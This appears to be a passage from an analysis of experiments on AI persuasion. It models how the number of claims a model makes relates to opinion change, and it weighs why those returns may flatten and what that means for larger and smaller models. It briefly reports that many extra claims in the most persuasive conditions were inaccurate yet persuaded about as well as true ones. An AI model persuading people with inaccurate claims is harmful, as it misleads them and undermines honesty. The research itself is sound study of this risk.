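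The second study's conversations averaged 5.0 claims over the eight prompts, but about 44 percent of those with Llama models already used reward modelling. Removing its effect leaves a rough starting count of 4.5. The average also includes some GPT models, so the Llama models may have started somewhat higher or lower.

With 4.5 claims at the start, the gain from added claims is k × ln(5.65 / 4.5). The table shows what share of the 2.32 pp gain comes from added claims for three starting counts.

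| Claims before reward modelling | Share at 2.6 pp per doubling | Share at 1.2 pp per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 24% |
| 4.5 | 37% | 17% |
| 9 | 19% | 9% |

Flattening can therefore raise the share of the gain that claims account for, because the Llama models started at claim counts where each additional claim adds the most. At the most likely starting count, claims still account for well under half of the gain on either curve. The gentler curve is the better guide because it comes from the same experiments and the same way of counting. It gives a share of 17 percent, close to the 15 percent on a straight line. Better arguments, or something else not captured by the count, would still have to account for most of the gain.

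The steeper curve, at 2.6 pp per doubling, also implies that the rise from 3.9 claims to about 11 with OpenAI's update to GPT-4o added 3.9 pp, more than the whole gain of 3.5 pp. That is possible if the update made the model less persuasive in some other way, but it is more likely that the curve is too steep. At 1.2 pp per doubling, the added claims would account for 1.8 pp, about half of the gain.

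### Why would returns flatten?

The 37th claim could add less persuasion than the 12th for several reasons, which have different implications for how persuasive AI could become.

Part of the explanation may be the opinion scale, which ends at 100, so someone who starts at 90 can move up by only 10 points. In the 2026 contest, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 pp among people whose starting opinion was at the 25th percentile and 3.7 pp among those at the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues note that less room for change may partly explain the smaller lead.

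The 2025 results suggest that the limit of the attitude scale does not yet restrict persuasion much. Among participants who initially disagreed with the stance, the effect was 26.1 pp in the most persuasive conditions and 15.2 pp in the average condition. This 10.9 pp gain is much larger than the 6.5 pp gain among all participants, so people with more room on the scale kept moving. Researchers could fit the curve only to initial opponents, and if it straightened out, the scale would be the main cause of the flattening.

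Attention is another limit. The unconstrained AI wrote about 1,900 words per conversation (6.5 messages of 294 words), which take about 8 minutes to read at a normal speed of around 240 words per minute. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and people also had to write replies in that time, so some probably skimmed. The count includes every claim the AI made, so if people read only half of the later ones, the returns would seem to shrink even if each claim they read was equally persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that a rapid stream of claims may leave people unable to tell what matters most.

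The claims may get worse as their number grows. An AI that uses its strongest evidence early has only weaker evidence left, and it may repeat itself, which counting claims message by message would mostly not reveal. The added claims also seem to be less accurate. The most persuasive 2025 conditions had about 17 more claims than the average one, and about 35 percent of those extra claims were inaccurate, roughly twice the usual share. False claims seem to persuade people about as well as true ones, so the inaccuracy does not itself explain flattening, but it suggests that the models were running out of good claims.

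The three explanations that Hackenburg and colleagues give for why claims help also imply different shapes. If every claim adds a little persuasion independently of the others, the relationship should be a straight line until people reach the end of the scale. If a long list works by being more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular person, the relationship should saturate. Suppose that each claim has a 10 percent chance of being that argument. The chance that at least one is suitable is

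1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 72 percent with 12 claims and 98 percent with 37. Doubling the number again would add almost nothing. If the chance is only 3 percent per claim, the figures are 31 percent and 68 percent, and another doubling would raise the chance to about 90 percent. The point at which returns flatten therefore depends on how often a claim hits its target, which nobody has measured.

If people instead treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, the returns might stop once the AI has made enough claims to seem like a lot. The difference between 3 and 10 arguments is obvious to a reader, but few people would notice the difference between 37 and 44.

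### Counts that do not belong on the same curve

Researchers used different methods to extract claims, so the counts from the experiments cannot be combined into one curve from a few claims to more than 40.

In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, the baseline AI made 26.2 claims per conversation. But across that experiment, 24 percent of the distinct claims were minimal statements that did not bear on whether the theory was true, such as that federalism divides power between national and state governments. Under the 2025 procedure, GPT-4o was told to leave out very obvious statements, so it might have counted about 20 claims or fewer in the same conversations. On the steeper logarithmic curve, going from 26 claims to 20 changes the predicted effect by about 1 pp, which is as large as many of the differences discussed here.

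Comparing proportional changes within a single study is safer. If one method always finds 30 percent more claims than another, every point shifts by the same distance on a logarithmic axis, so the gain per doubling stays the same. The gain per claim still changes, because it depends on what counts as one claim. The gain per doubling also changes if the percentage gap between the methods is larger in dense conversations than in sparse ones.

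The conspiracy results give limited support for flattening over a straight line at the 2025 slope. When the AI had to be concise, it made about a third fewer claims, a fall of 0.57 doublings. This should weaken the effect by 1.5 points under the steeper curve and 0.7 under the gentler one. The measured effect was slightly stronger, with an interval that allows a loss of up to 1.5 points. The interval includes the gentler prediction and just reaches the steeper one, but excludes the loss implied by the straight line's constant 0.30 points per claim. However, the short answers may have had other advantages, and Costello and colleagues estimate that their comparisons could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 to 7 points.

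The loss for the single message in the second experiment, 2.4 points per doubling, is closer to the steeper curve, but part of it may come from the AI being unable to answer objections.

### What saturation would mean for better models

If returns flatten, adding claims helps models that make few claims much more than models that already make many. Suppose a new training method adds 10 claims to a conversation. On the gentler curve, a model that previously made 5 claims would gain 1.9 pp, and one that made 37 would gain 0.4 pp. On a straight line at 0.30 pp per claim, both would gain 3 pp. With flattening returns, small open models could catch up by becoming more informative, while the most fact-heavy models would gain little from adding more claims.

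This changes the gains to expect from scale. The 2025 forecast was that a tenfold increase in computation would add 1.59 percentage points. The table shows how many claims a model that already makes 37 would need to achieve that gain through claims alone.

| Assumed relationship | Claims needed per conversation |
|---|---|
| Straight line, 0.30 pp per claim | 42 |
| Logarithm, 2.6 pp per doubling | 57 |
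| Logarithm, 1.2 pp per doubling | 93 |

At 6.5 messages per conversation, 93 claims would be about 14 per message. People would probably not read them all, and if returns saturate, even 93 might not be enough. Any substantial gain among such models would have to come mostly from something else, such as choosing evidence that addresses the person's own concerns. Added claims would then account for a smaller share of the gain as claim density rose, even if they accounted for a large share among earlier models.

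For small models, flattening could have the opposite effect. If returns were linear, it would take about 25 extra claims to produce the 7.5 pp gap between Llama 405B and Qwen 0.5B. If each doubling of claims added 2.6 pp, a rise from 1 claim to between 7 and 8 would be enough. At 1.2 pp per doubling, the number of claims would have to rise almost eightyfold, which is unrealistic. Claims could therefore explain nearly all of the gain from scale among small models or only a minor part of it, depending on the gain per doubling, which the experiments have not established.

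Persuasion could also keep increasing after the returns to added claims flatten. Reward modelling made the Llama models more persuasive when they were making only a handful of claims, and most of that gain seems to have come from something other than making more claims. Some conversations are not close to the point where returns would flatten. The frontier models in the third study averaged 4.3 claims when the prompt told them to be as persuasive as possible, and 21.8 with the information prompt. A person who wants a more persuasive AI can get most of the available claims by changing the prompt, without waiting for a larger model.
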